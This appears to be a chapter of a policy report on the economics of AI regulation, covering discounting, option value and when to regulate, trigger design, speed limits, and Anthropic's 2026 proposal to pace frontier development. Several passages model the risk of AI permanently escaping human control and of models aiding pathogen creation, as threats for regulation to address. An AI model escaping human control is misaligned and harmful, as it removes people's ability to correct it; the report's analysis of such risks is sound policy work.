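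The best argument for counting everyone equally is that a person's date of birth doesn't affect how much their suffering matters. A child poisoned by buried waste in 2200 will be in as much pain as one poisoned today, and had no say in burying it. Ramsey called discounting later people's well-being "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination. The philosopher John Rawls and the economist Robert Solow also rejected it. The British government's 2006 Stern Review of climate change discounted later well-being by only 0.1 percent a year. It discounted money at a higher rate, 1.4 percent, because it expected later generations to be richer.

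The best argument for discounting is that giving later harms equal weight can require almost unlimited sacrifice. Money invested today grows and can benefit many future generations, so each generation would always do more good by saving more. The economist Tjalling Koopmans showed that, under certain assumptions, this could require people to postpone all consumption forever. Kenneth Arrow concluded that some impatience is justified. Critics reply that Koopmans assumed an infinite future, but a very long finite one would still mean heavy sacrifice. Wilfred Beckerman and Cameron Hepburn add that people may reasonably care more about those close to them, as parents do about their own children, and that this concern can fade with each generation.

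William Nordhaus argued that the Stern Review imposed its own ethics on the public, whose saving and borrowing implied a much higher discount rate. He used 5.5 percent. A harm of 100 units a century from now counts as 25 today at the Stern Review's rate and 0.5 at Nordhaus's. But people who save for retirement are making choices about their own lives, and market rates cannot reflect the preferences of people who haven't been born.

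Extinction would prevent future people from existing, unlike toxic waste, which would harm them. Choosing a discount rate doesn't settle how bad this would be. Some philosophers think that losing all those lives would be by far the worst part of extinction. Others think that nobody is wronged by never being born, so the loss consists mainly of the deaths of people alive at the time. Someone could hold the second view and still give full weight to everyone who will exist.

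A government that accepts Jones's 1 percent risk doesn't need to decide how much to value future generations, because the lives of people already alive justify the spending. The question matters more to a government that thinks the risk is small. Jones values each future generation at twice the remaining lives of the present one, since newborns have longer to live. Counting three or four future generations would therefore multiply the value at stake by seven or nine, enough to make some spending roughly worthwhile even at the superforecasters' estimate of 0.05 percent a decade.

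To keep this dispute visible, Freeman and Groom suggest using one official rate for the present value and also publishing the undiscounted benefits and costs year by year. A minister comparing a fraud program with a pandemic safeguard could then see how many people each would protect in the 2030s and in the 2090s, and decide openly how much the people protected later should count.

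## Deciding whether to regulate now or wait

A government that knows what a rule would cost and what harm it might prevent can still put off the decision until it knows more. In the 1970s, economists debating forests and motorways worked out when waiting is worthwhile. Some people now use their theory to argue against passing AI laws, and others use it to argue for slowing AI down, mainly because they disagree about which step is irreversible.

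### Option value

*Option value* is the extra worth of a choice that leaves later choices open until more is known. The classic account is *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974). *Kenneth Arrow on Public Goods, Public Policy, and Environmental Economics* (Dasgupta, 2017) presents a simple version of Arrow and Fisher's model.

Suppose mining a forest would earn 10 this year. Next year, there is a 60 percent chance that the mine earns another 40, and a 40 percent chance that the forest turns out to have held something precious, such as a medicinal plant, resulting in a loss of 50. Mining now is worth 10 + (0.6 × 40) − (0.4 × 50) = 14, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Waiting a year, then mining only if the forest holds nothing precious, is worth 0.6 × 40 = 24.

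In general, if *B* is this year's gain from development, *p* the chance of the bad outcome, *H* the loss it brings next year and *r* the discount rate, the government should develop now only if:

B > p × H ÷ (1 + r)

If people could restore the forest, any positive *B* would be enough. The right-hand side is the option value of conservation, which is 20 here if *r* is zero. This value doesn't depend on risk aversion, since a planner who cares only about average outcomes should also wait.

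Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year, using the example of a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often.

Both results hold only if people learn something while they wait. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty. The chapter also describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. A planner with a poor estimate of the harm should probably improve that estimate first.

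The original proofs cover all-or-nothing choices, or benefits that rise linearly. Passing a bill is close to an all-or-nothing choice, but how strict to make it is a matter of degree. Economists have argued since 1980 about whether the result extends to such choices. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, conclude that it usually does and that the exceptions are unlikely to matter much in practice.

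### A two-period example

A technology has a 30 percent chance of being dangerous, in which case it causes harm of 100 in each of two periods. A rule would prevent the harm at a cost of 40 per period, and once passed it is permanent. Everyone learns the truth after the first period. Without discounting, the government's choices compare as follows:

| Choice | Expected cost | Value compared with never regulating |
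|---|---|---|
| Never regulate | 0.3 × 200 = 60 | 0 |
| Act now | 2 × 40 = 80 | −20 |
| Wait, then act if dangerous | 0.3 × (100 + 40) = 42 | 18 |

Waiting is worth 18 only if the rule can be ready for the second period. Suppose that requires early preparation, such as drafting and hiring, which costs 5. Waiting while preparing is then worth 13. Waiting without preparing is worth 0, because the government will have no rule to bring in if it learns the technology is dangerous.

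Now suppose the dangerous case also causes an irreversible loss, *X*, in the first period, which only immediate action prevents. Acting now is then worth 0.3*X* − 20, while preparing is still worth 13. Acting now is better once *X* exceeds 110, only slightly more than one period of the ordinary harm.

At a 30 percent probability, acting now fails even an ordinary cost-benefit test. The theory matters more at 50 percent, where acting now is worth 20 and waiting is worth 30 (if the rule needs no preparation). Officials who compared acting now only with never acting would pass the rule and be 10 worse off than if they had waited. They would make this mistake at any probability between 40 and 57 percent.

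Much of the cost of acting early comes from the rule being permanent. Suppose the government could repeal the rule after one period and still learn the truth while it was in force. At 50 percent, acting now would then cost 40 + (0.5 × 40) = 60 instead of 80, and would be worth 40, which is more than waiting would be worth.

### When both the rule and the harm are hard to undo

Regulators have reason to wait if a rule would be hard to repeal, but they also have reason to act early if the harm it would prevent is irreversible. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) shows that these two reasons can be almost equally strong.

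In Pindyck's example, a rule that ends pollution costs $2 billion, which can't be recovered. Factories emit 300,000 tons a year, and each ton does $20 of damage a year for as long as it remains. Each year, 2 percent of the pollution dissipates naturally. In ten years everyone will learn whether the damage from then on is $10 or $30 a ton. The two outcomes are equally likely.

Waiting ten years is worth $87 million more than adopting the rule now, because there is a 50 percent chance that the government will never have to spend the $2 billion. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would instead favor adopting the rule, since it puts the rule's value at $0.5 billion. If nature removes only 1 percent of the pollution a year, the damage lasts longer, and adopting the rule now is worth $162 million more than waiting.

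Pindyck then widens the range of possible damage from $10 or $30 a ton to $0 or $40. The average is the same, but the advantage of waiting rises from $87 million to $506 million. If the damage proves high, the government will adopt the rule in year ten anyway, so waiting saves it the $2 billion only if the damage proves low.

Wide disagreement about AI risk is not in itself a reason to delay regulating catastrophic risks. In Pindyck's example, pollution does damage in proportion to its amount, and in year ten the government can still prevent most of the later harm. If the government learned in year ten that an AI system had permanently escaped human control, it would be too late for any rule to help.

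The Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University considers irreversibility a structural feature of regulation. Its paper *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* cites Deloitte's estimate that 67.4 percent of US regulations have never been updated. It also cites the Patriot Act, which was due to expire in 2005 but which Congress has extended several times.

The Deloitte figure is weak evidence, because officials may leave a rule alone when it works. Governments also change course more easily than the figure suggests. The EU postponed its rules on hiring software before they applied, and the White House took little more than a year to withdraw its 2023 guidance on cost-benefit analysis. But even when a rule is short-lived, companies can't recover what they have already spent on compliance.

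### Rinehart's case for not passing AI bills

Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *The Value of Waiting* (2025) that when AI develops faster than the law, the widening gap is often a reason to wait and see where problems arise, though many people want new statutes to close it. He applies the concept of option value to AI legislation. A regulator holds what finance calls a *real option*, the right but not the obligation to act later. A new rule uses up some of that flexibility, so its benefits have to outweigh this loss as well as its other drawbacks.

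Rinehart adds that waiting does not leave AI unregulated. The US federal government already has more than 500 AI-relevant regulations, standards and other governance documents. It also has powers over consumer protection and product recalls, and courts have decided many cases on algorithmic discrimination. Rinehart accepts that companies want clear rules, but thinks hurried state laws could leave everyone worse off than no new law. Rinehart would leave speculative risks to the federal government, and thinks that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention".

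This argument assumes that waiting will provide information, that the government will still be able to act when the information arrives, and that the harm in the meantime is bearable. In the 50 percent version of the example, waiting was worth 30 and a permanent rule was worth 20. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Problem with waiting | Waiting is still better if |
|---|---|
| The truth may not come out | The chance that it does is above 50% |
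| The government may lose its power to act | The chance of keeping it is above 67% |
| The dangerous case brings an irreversible first-period loss | The loss is below 20 |

Smaller problems can combine to reduce the value of waiting. If the chance of learning the truth and the chance of keeping the power to act are each 80 percent, waiting is worth 20.8, only slightly more than acting now.

Rinehart says little about where the information will come from. A rejected job applicant may never find out that software made the decision, and the developers of a frontier model know far more about its faults than any official does, so somebody needs the authority to investigate. If detection matters most, that is a reason to pass at least one kind of AI law early, one that requires companies to report incidents and let outsiders test their models.

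Existing law is a good backstop for some harms. For example, an employer that discriminates breaks the law whether or not it uses AI. But the figure of 500 mixes binding regulations with standards and other documents, so it is a poor measure of what officials could order a developer to do at short notice. Rinehart's point about the states concerns who should regulate rather than when, since a federal law could also come too early or too late.

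Attempts to act late have sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) describes several examples. Governments forced a switch away from leaded petrol and from the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer after the harm was clear. By contrast, large numbers of drivers have only recently begun to switch to electric cars, although these competed with petrol cars at the start of the twentieth century and people have known for decades that petrol cars pollute more. The US Navy's choice of light-water reactors for submarines led private companies to build that type for civilian power, although heavy-water reactors were probably safer. By the time the public became alarmed about safety, the alternatives had fallen far behind.

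Legal liability can make waiting to regulate more acceptable. Gans finds that making developers pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them in advance, because the prospect of paying affects what they build. This supports Rinehart's position on fraud and discrimination. The argument is much weaker for a pandemic, because no company could pay for the damage.

### Should AI spread slowly while people learn?

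Arrow and Fisher advise delaying whichever step is irreversible. For Rinehart, the irreversible step is passing the law. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply the same reasoning to AI adoption and conclude that adoption should be slow.

In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster arrives, some of the sectors that switched cannot switch back, and the damage grows with the technology's power. Nobody knows at first whether the technology is disastrous, but each year without a disaster makes that less likely. If *μ* is the probability that the technology is disastrous and *λ* is the yearly rate at which a disaster would arrive if it is, then *μ* falls at the rate *λμ*(1 − *μ*) until a disaster arrives.

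Acemoglu and Lensman give an example with a 20 percent initial probability that a new technology is dangerous, in which case disaster arrives at a rate of 5 percent a year. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that it is dangerous falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. In their model, society should adopt the technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, then in others as confidence grows. They assume that half the sectors using it could not switch back to the old technology, and that damage would be one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent, full adoption takes about 40 years on the best path.

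If it grows by 3.8 percent a year, the best path takes almost 60 years. This path is more cautious because a more powerful technology would do more damage, and because faster growth makes the distant future so valuable that the loss from a few years' delay is relatively small.

Without regulation, companies would adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman would correct this with a tax for each sector or, if that is impractical, by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. They acknowledge that their numbers are uncertain, so the 40 and 60 years shouldn't be taken as a timetable.

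The result depends on people learning at the same speed however little they use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman make this assumption mostly for simplicity. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that people discover harm only by using AI, and that wider use makes discovery more likely.

Suppose the rule in the two-period example is now a one-period ban on the technology, and the cost of 40 is the benefits people lose under the ban. The probability of danger is again 30 percent. The last two columns give the total expected loss from harm and lost benefits over both periods.

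| How people learn | Can they stop using it later? | Allow now | Ban for one period |
|---|---|---|---|
| With time | Yes | 42 | 52 |
| With time | No | 60 | 52 |
| Through use | Yes | 42 | 70 |
| Through use | No | 60 | 70 |

The ban is better only in the second row, which is Acemoglu and Lensman's case. It gives up 40 in the first period but keeps the government from being stuck with a dangerous technology in the second. In the lower two rows, officials learn nothing from the ban. They face the same 30 percent odds one period later and allow the technology then, so the ban loses 40 without any benefit.

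If use is reversible, learning through use can justify trying a technology even when its expected harm in the first period exceeds its benefits. At a 50 percent chance of harm, one period of use brings expected harm of 50 and benefits of 40. If the government never tries the technology, it loses benefits of 80 over the two periods. If it tries the technology for one period and stops if it proves harmful, the expected loss is 50 + (0.5 × 40) = 70, where the second term is the 50 percent chance of giving up the second period's benefits.

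Gans finds that when use is irreversible, even an optimistic government may do best to limit it somewhat. In the last row of the table, allowing about 78 percent of full use in the first period is slightly better than allowing all of it. *Economic Policy*, the journal that published Gans's paper, therefore goes too far when it says in *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* that real-world learning leaves "no reason to delay".

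Neither assumption fits AI as a whole. According to Gans, laboratory tests work best when a product behaves the same way outside the laboratory, and worst when the harm depends on how people change their behavior. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose an intermediate approach in which a regulator would first choose between immediate release and a limited trial, then use the trial's results to approve or withdraw the system. A trial helps only if it is small enough to stop. In *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, Charlier considers genetically modified organisms and shows that the usual case for waiting can disappear when the release that would provide the information is itself irreversible.

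### Fraud, schools and pandemics

Officials already know that voice-clone fraud causes harm, so by waiting they could learn only whether a remedy works. Suppose the call-back rule for banks costs $100 million a year and has an 80 percent chance of preventing $240 million of fraud annually and a 20 percent chance of preventing none. Its expected gain in the first year is (0.8 × $240 million) − $100 million = $92 million.

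The government should require banks to make the calls now and check the results after a year. Trying the rule is the quickest way to learn whether it works, and banks can stop making the calls later. Gans's reasoning about AI also applies here, since some rules have to be used before anyone can judge them. Fraud is already illegal, as Rinehart would point out, but that doesn't require a bank to call anyone.

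Waiting even a year to regulate chatbots in schools may be risky, although the damage will build up slowly if pupils learn less because software does their thinking. Acemoglu and Lensman use secondary schools as their example of a decision that may be impossible to reverse, even after the harm to learning becomes clear. By then, teachers will have rewritten their courses and pupils will have formed habits.

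Laboratory tests would miss much of this. A short trial can measure whether a chatbot helps pupils with an algebra exercise, but not how well they write after five years of relying on one, or whether its benefits as a personal tutor eventually outweigh the damage. That is a reason to learn from real use instead, but Gans's assumption that wider use always reveals more fails here, because if every school adopts chatbots at once, researchers have no similar schools without them for comparison.

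A ministry could let some schools adopt classroom chatbots and ask others to wait, then compare the pupils. Gans recommends small experiments of this kind in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), while it is still possible to limit the damage. A permanent national ban or a national contract to put a chatbot in every classroom would be premature.

Nobody should rely on the use of released models to learn about the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic, since the decisive evidence would be an attack. Waiting without an attack also provides little information. With Acemoglu and Lensman's numbers, one quiet year lowers the probability of disaster from 20 percent to 19.2 percent, and a quiet year with today's models is poor evidence about next year's. Useful information has to come from testing, before release, whether a model helps people make pathogens. If the developer publishes the weights first,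 the government loses much of its power to respond to the results.

Waiting is therefore a poor choice for security and testing rules. Suppose the chance of such a pandemic is 0.1 percent a year, the rules would cut that chance by a tenth, and the loss would be the $8 trillion from the earlier example. Each year without the rules then adds 0.001 × 0.1 × $8 trillion = $800 million in expected losses. If the rules cost less than that a year and the government can repeal them at little cost, it should adopt them now, whatever it might learn by waiting.

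Licenses that restrict AI development are harder to justify on the same evidence. The public loses benefits every year they are in force, and developers who move abroad may not come back after a repeal. Unless officials think a catastrophe is fairly likely and close, it is better to prepare the licensing law but wait to pass it while the tests continue.

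## Preparing to act later: expertise, triggers and limits on pace

A government that has drafted a licensing law but not passed it still needs staff who could administer the licenses and a way to tell when to introduce licensing. It must also decide how fast AI companies may develop their systems in the meantime.

### Building the capacity to regulate

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, advise governments to hold off on strict AI rules while quickly building the ability to write good ones. They start from four assumptions:

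- There is a real possibility that within ten years developers will build *transformative AI*, which would change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks they will bring or how best to handle them.
- A technology this powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will need some government oversight.
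- Governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight, so they can't wait until the technology exists.

The fourth assumption applies the latest-start rule to institutions, because expertise also takes time to build. The first is easy to accept after this year's forecasts. Libertarians might dispute the third, and Winter and Bullock reply that nobody wants a free market in nuclear weapons. The analogy is persuasive only for AI with comparable military power, which is the kind they have in mind.

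Their main proposals are cheap for companies:

- **Reporting.** Developers would confidentially send a federal agency their safety test results and details of how they protect their models' weights. Under a draft rule from the Biden administration, later abandoned, about five companies would each have sent one email every few months. Less sensitive facts could be published, as California and New York already require, and auditors would later check both.
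- **Whistleblower protection.** Employees could warn a designated agency about a serious danger even if nobody had broken a law.
- **Testing.** Governments would test frontier models themselves and subsidize independent testers.
- **Flexible definitions.** An agency would decide which models count as "frontier" and update the definition, because legislatures are slow to amend statutes.
- **Security.** Governments would write standards for protecting weights and could make them a condition of public contracts. A developer can delay releasing a dangerous model only if nobody has stolen it.

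Winter and Bullock also suggest a reserve corps of private experts whom the government could call up in an emergency. They leave out wider emergency powers because a government could use them against its opponents. They cite the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think officials misused such powers to punish the company for taking a lawful position in a contract negotiation.

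### Is almost any cost justified?

Winter and Bullock think governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on these preparations. They argue that a measure with a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing and a 5 percent chance of making the arrival of transformative AI go better still repays its cost a thousand times over. The only downside they would weigh seriously is harm to innovation.

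Winter and Bullock's test compares each measure with doing nothing, but a government short of staff has to compare it with the best other use of those staff. Suppose five model testers could either build an information-sharing system, which has a 5 percent chance of helping, or test models before release, which has a 10 percent chance of helping just as much. Both uses easily pass the test, but choosing the first halves the chance of success.

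Their argument is stronger when it comes to money. The American testing center's budget of $10 million a year is so small that doubling it would hardly affect any other program. Political support is scarcer, since a minister who can win only one dispute with industry has to choose which one.

The proposals also differ in how much staff time they take. Whistleblower protection takes little until someone comes forward. If five companies report every quarter and an expert spends two weeks on each report, reading them takes 40 weeks a year, or most of one person's job. A serious testing program might need dozens of people. Whistleblower protection and quarterly reporting are therefore worthwhile even for a small regulator, but it would have to weigh testing against everything else its experts could do.

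### Unused powers and silent harms

Winter and Bullock accept that officials who have been given the means to intervene may start to imagine reasons to do so, and they rely on elected politicians to restrain them. It seems at least as likely that the government will fail to act when it should. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. In September, the four biggest AI labs all endorsed slower development within a nine-hour period, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Trump and Congress were not rushing to act, according to PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). If the government hesitates when the companies themselves ask for rules, it may also hesitate when a test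 goes badly.

Preparation is worth little if nobody uses it. In the two-period example, preparing cost 5 and made a later rule worth 18, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that the government will act when it should is above 28 percent. One reader commented on Bullock's (2026) article summarizing the plan that the harder problem is deciding when to exercise the option. Government capacity can also shrink. Another reader pointed out that the Supreme Court had just ended the Federal Trade Commission's independence from the president, which makes it harder to build up expert staff.

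Slow harms pose another problem because they may never produce an incident that prompts action. Employment among young South Koreans fell by 285,000 over four years, or about 6,000 jobs a month, and no single month's loss would have justified an emergency session of parliament. For such harms, a set date is a better trigger than an event. Parliament could pass a retraining program that begins in 2029 unless ministers publish evidence that it is unnecessary, so that workers would be protected even if the government took no further action.

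### How ready are governments?

Qiao and colleagues assessed how prepared 24 countries were for frontier AI risks, using 22 indicators and public information up to 31 August 2026. The table gives the share of countries with what they call relatively stable arrangements.

| Arrangement | Share of countries |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Laws, policies and ethical rules | More than half |
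| Safety research and risk modeling | Nearly half |
| Public reporting and records of safety commitments | More than 40% |
| Red teaming and safety audits | Fewer than 40% |
| Reporting of incidents and near misses | Fewer than 30% |
| Controls on deployment and on what AI systems may do | About one-fifth |

Governments are much better at writing rules than at finding out when to use them. Qiao and colleagues also found clear gaps in emergency response and in joint exercises between countries. High-income countries were better prepared overall.

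The assessment isn't a ranking, and the sample isn't globally representative. Public documents can also understate or overstate what a government can do, since a security service may have testers it doesn't advertise and a ministry may have an incident-reporting scheme that nobody uses. Even so, a government in the bottom rows of the table would struggle to run the kind of trigger described next.

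### How to write a trigger

A *trigger* is an observable condition, fixed in advance, that brings a prepared measure into force. Winter and Bullock recommend such "if-then" rules as an alternative to ordinary regulation. Here is an invented trigger for the licensing law, based on whether a model helps amateurs make pathogens:

- **Indicator:** the share of untrained volunteers who complete a harmless laboratory task that requires similar skills to making a pathogen. One group of 100 uses the model, and another 100 use only a search engine.
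- **Threshold:** at least twice as many people succeed with the model, in two separate trials.
- **Who measures:** the national testing institute, which chooses the volunteers and publishes the result within 30 days.
- **What follows:** developers need a license to release any model that is at least as capable. No minister has to sign anything.
- **Expiry:** the requirement lapses after two years unless parliament renews it.

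The second trial is there to prevent false alarms. Suppose 10 percent of volunteers succeed with a search engine alone. The chance of reaching the threshold then depends on how much the model really helps:

| Real success rate with the model | One trial reaches the threshold | Both trials do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (no help) | 7% | 0.5% |
| 20% (doubled) | 54% | 29% |
| 30% (tripled) | 91% | 84% |

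If the institute tests ten harmless models a year, a single-trial rule has about a 53 percent chance of at least one false alarm, and the two-trial rule about 5 percent. But the two-trial rule would miss most models that only double the success rate. If officials think doubling is too dangerous, they need larger trials or a lower threshold.

The threshold must also leave time for the measure to work. Suppose losses from automated scam calls double every six months, and a government considers $800 million a year intolerable. Its statistics are six months old when they appear, and the measure takes another twelve months to work. Losses will double three times in those 18 months, so the threshold should be $100 million a year in reported losses.

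California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, shows how a threshold can fail. It would have imposed safety duties only on models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but the gap is too large for them to bring the total above the threshold. The bill used training cost as a proxy for danger, and that proxy became unreliable. Had the bill become law, legislators would have had to pass another one to correct the number.

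Winter and Bullock would have left the definition to an agency. They acknowledge that the fixed sum was probably meant to assure startups that the duties would never apply to them. Delegation makes a rule easier to update, but also easier to extend to people who were promised an exemption. A legislature could limit such extensions by letting the agency change the indicator but not the kind of developer the rule covers.

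There are usually warning signs when a trigger is failing. Developers may start releasing models that score just under the threshold, or the institute may stop publishing results because it has lost its budget. The clearest sign is a serious incident involving a model that never came close to the threshold. Officials should also rehearse the response once a year, because if nobody can process license applications when the trigger fires, officials will either ignore it or every release will halt.

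### Speed limits

Unlike a trigger, which restrains companies only once it fires, a limit on pace restrains them throughout, giving regulators time to learn. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, prove that under certain conditions an *adaptive speed limit* is the best such policy. The regulator caps how far a company can scale up its technology in each period, and raises or holds the cap as evidence comes in. For example, a company might be allowed 10 units of computing power this year, then 20 next year if tests go well or 10 if they go badly.

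Their model combines learning over time, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's, with learning through use, as in Gans's, and assumes that nobody can scale the technology back down. In the model, the company knows at least as much as the regulator but wants to move too fast, because it either bears less than its share of the harm or captures an outsized share of the gains.

The regulator sets the speed limit at the level it would choose if it ran the company. A company with private evidence of danger may stay below the limit, and society gains from this caution because even a company biased toward speed chose it. The regulator therefore does at least as well as it would by steering the technology directly, whatever the company knows. No tax or fixed ceiling can guarantee a better worst-case result. If the technology comes in a finite number of levels, the speed limit is also the only policy with this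 guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

The guarantee is about the worst case, so another policy could do better on average. Koh and Sanguanmoo also assume that the regulator can see how far the company has scaled and can impose a penalty large enough to stop it going further. Their model has one company and no foreign rival, so the theorem doesn't cover a government whose own limit lets another country take the lead. It also doesn't determine how high the cap should be.

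### A risk ceiling and a deadline

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) asks whether a government can promise both to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay AI by no more than a year, the time a rival would need to catch up.

The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI, and the risk of it has two sources. *State hazard* comes from operating a model and builds up every month it is in use. *Step hazard* comes from advancing to a stronger model, however long the advance takes. Safety research reduces both. Gan writes the hazard per month as:

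hazard = (*h* + *k* × speed) × e^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the state hazard of the current model, *k* is the step hazard for each unit of progress, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge.

Slowing down without doing safety research can therefore make things worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that operating today's model carries a 1 percent risk each month and moving to the next model carries a one-time risk of 3 percent. If the move takes three months, the total risk is about 3 + 3 = 6 percent. If it takes twelve months, the total is about 12 + 3 = 15 percent. The slower path is then safer only if safety research cuts that total by more than 60 percent.

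Gan's main scenario runs from AI that fully automates programming to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. At full speed, this progression takes 18 months. With no safety research, the last model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, which means a catastrophe after about 11 days on average. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month, which is 57 times lower, so safety research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times to reach it. If a company devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes a little over 2.9 months, and the research takes 17.2 months in total.

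The deadline allows 30 months (18 + 12), so 17.2 months of safety work would fit. But if safety research is less than 57 percent (17.2 ÷ 30) as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can both stay under the ceiling and meet the deadline. A government that can't rule this out has to choose between them.

Gan then constructs a policy that keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. The company spends a year on safety alone, then follows its original development path a year late. Because its computing power has quadrupled by then, development takes an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest still goes to safety. Even at 69 percent productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services.

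These results depend on assumptions that nobody has measured. The AI Futures Project supplied the 18 months, the 75 percent risk and a guess that government limits on risk would reduce that figure to about 40 percent. Gan treats those limits as a year-long pause and calculates how productive safety research must be for the guess to be correct, so the scenario can't be evidence that a pause would help this much. It does show how the promises constrain each other, even at a lower starting risk. Starting from 5 or 10 percent, as many AI researchers would, leaves the 57 and 69 percent requirements unchanged because Gan scales the ceiling down too.

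The best time to pause also depends on how long safety knowledge stays useful. If half of it becomes obsolete as AI models improve, and stronger models make safety research three times as productive, the best time to begin a year-long pause moves from the first month to about the ninth. Waiting until then lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 30 percent to 27, and it means nine more months of exposure if the risk model is wrong.

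How easily a rule can be enforced may matter more than any of these percentages. To enforce a ceiling, assessors must estimate the chance of catastrophe, which experts can't agree on. Inspectors could enforce a rule that companies must do their research with older models just by checking which model each company is using.

### What Anthropic proposed in 2026

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called in September for companies to slow the improvement of AI so that work on preventing harm could keep up. On 30 November the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned this into principles for legislation:

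- Developers would assess the risks each time they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and evaluators with roughly the access of an employee would work inside each company.
- The government could block releases, training or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, through a defined procedure.
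- For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to help build later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait.

The waiting period limits how fast AI can be used to improve AI, and it is the easiest of these limits to check. It still requires the evaluators inside companies. Placing two in each of five companies would take ten people, equal to more than a quarter of the 36-person EU unit described earlier.

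Amodei opposes a general pause but announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that it also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related work. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones.

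Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of what this achieves. The six-week postponement delays dangerous abilities by a median of only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues, so most of the progress does too. The estimates for waiting periods assume that companies keep them up throughout the period of rapid progress:

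| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The two analyses agree partly because they share the project's model, so they count as one piece of evidence. Both estimated delays are far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risk.

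Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is what Anthropic gives up, and the two or three days are what everyone else gains, so both figures can be right. Lifland's larger objection is that making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants an immediate pause in AI research, followed by negotiations for an international agreement. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) more bluntly compares the 14 days to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon.

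VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attacked the plan from the other side as "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means that companies bend regulation to serve their own interests, for example by making it too expensive for competitors to enter the market. The criticism fits some of the proposals better than others. If the required tests cost $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, but a challenger with $20 million would spend half. The waiting period, by contrast, most disadvantages whichever company has the strongest new model, which in late 2026 is often Anthropic.

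A company's interest in a rule is a reason to check the rule, but it doesn't show that the rule is bad. The government could pay for the tests and have its officials write the thresholds. If Anthropic still supported the law after those changes, it would be much harder to argue that the law reflects regulatory capture.

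## Dividing a fixed budget among risks

Testing models, running trigger trials and placing evaluators inside AI companies would all take staff from the hundred officials who handle fraud complaints. Each may be worth doing, but the government still has to decide how many officials to assign to it.

### The allocation rule

Suppose the least productive person on a fraud team prevents $1 million of harm a year, and one more model tester would prevent $3 million. Moving that person from fraud to testing would prevent an extra $2 million a year. Each further move gains less, because the fraud team has to give up more valuable work and the new testers take on less important tests. The ministry should stop when the next person would prevent the same amount of harm on either team.

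The harm prevented by the next unit of attention is its *marginal benefit*. If *x* officials working on a risk prevent harm of *B*(*x*), the marginal benefit is the slope of that curve, *B*′(*x*). The best split meets two conditions:

- Every risk that has staff has the same marginal benefit, λ.
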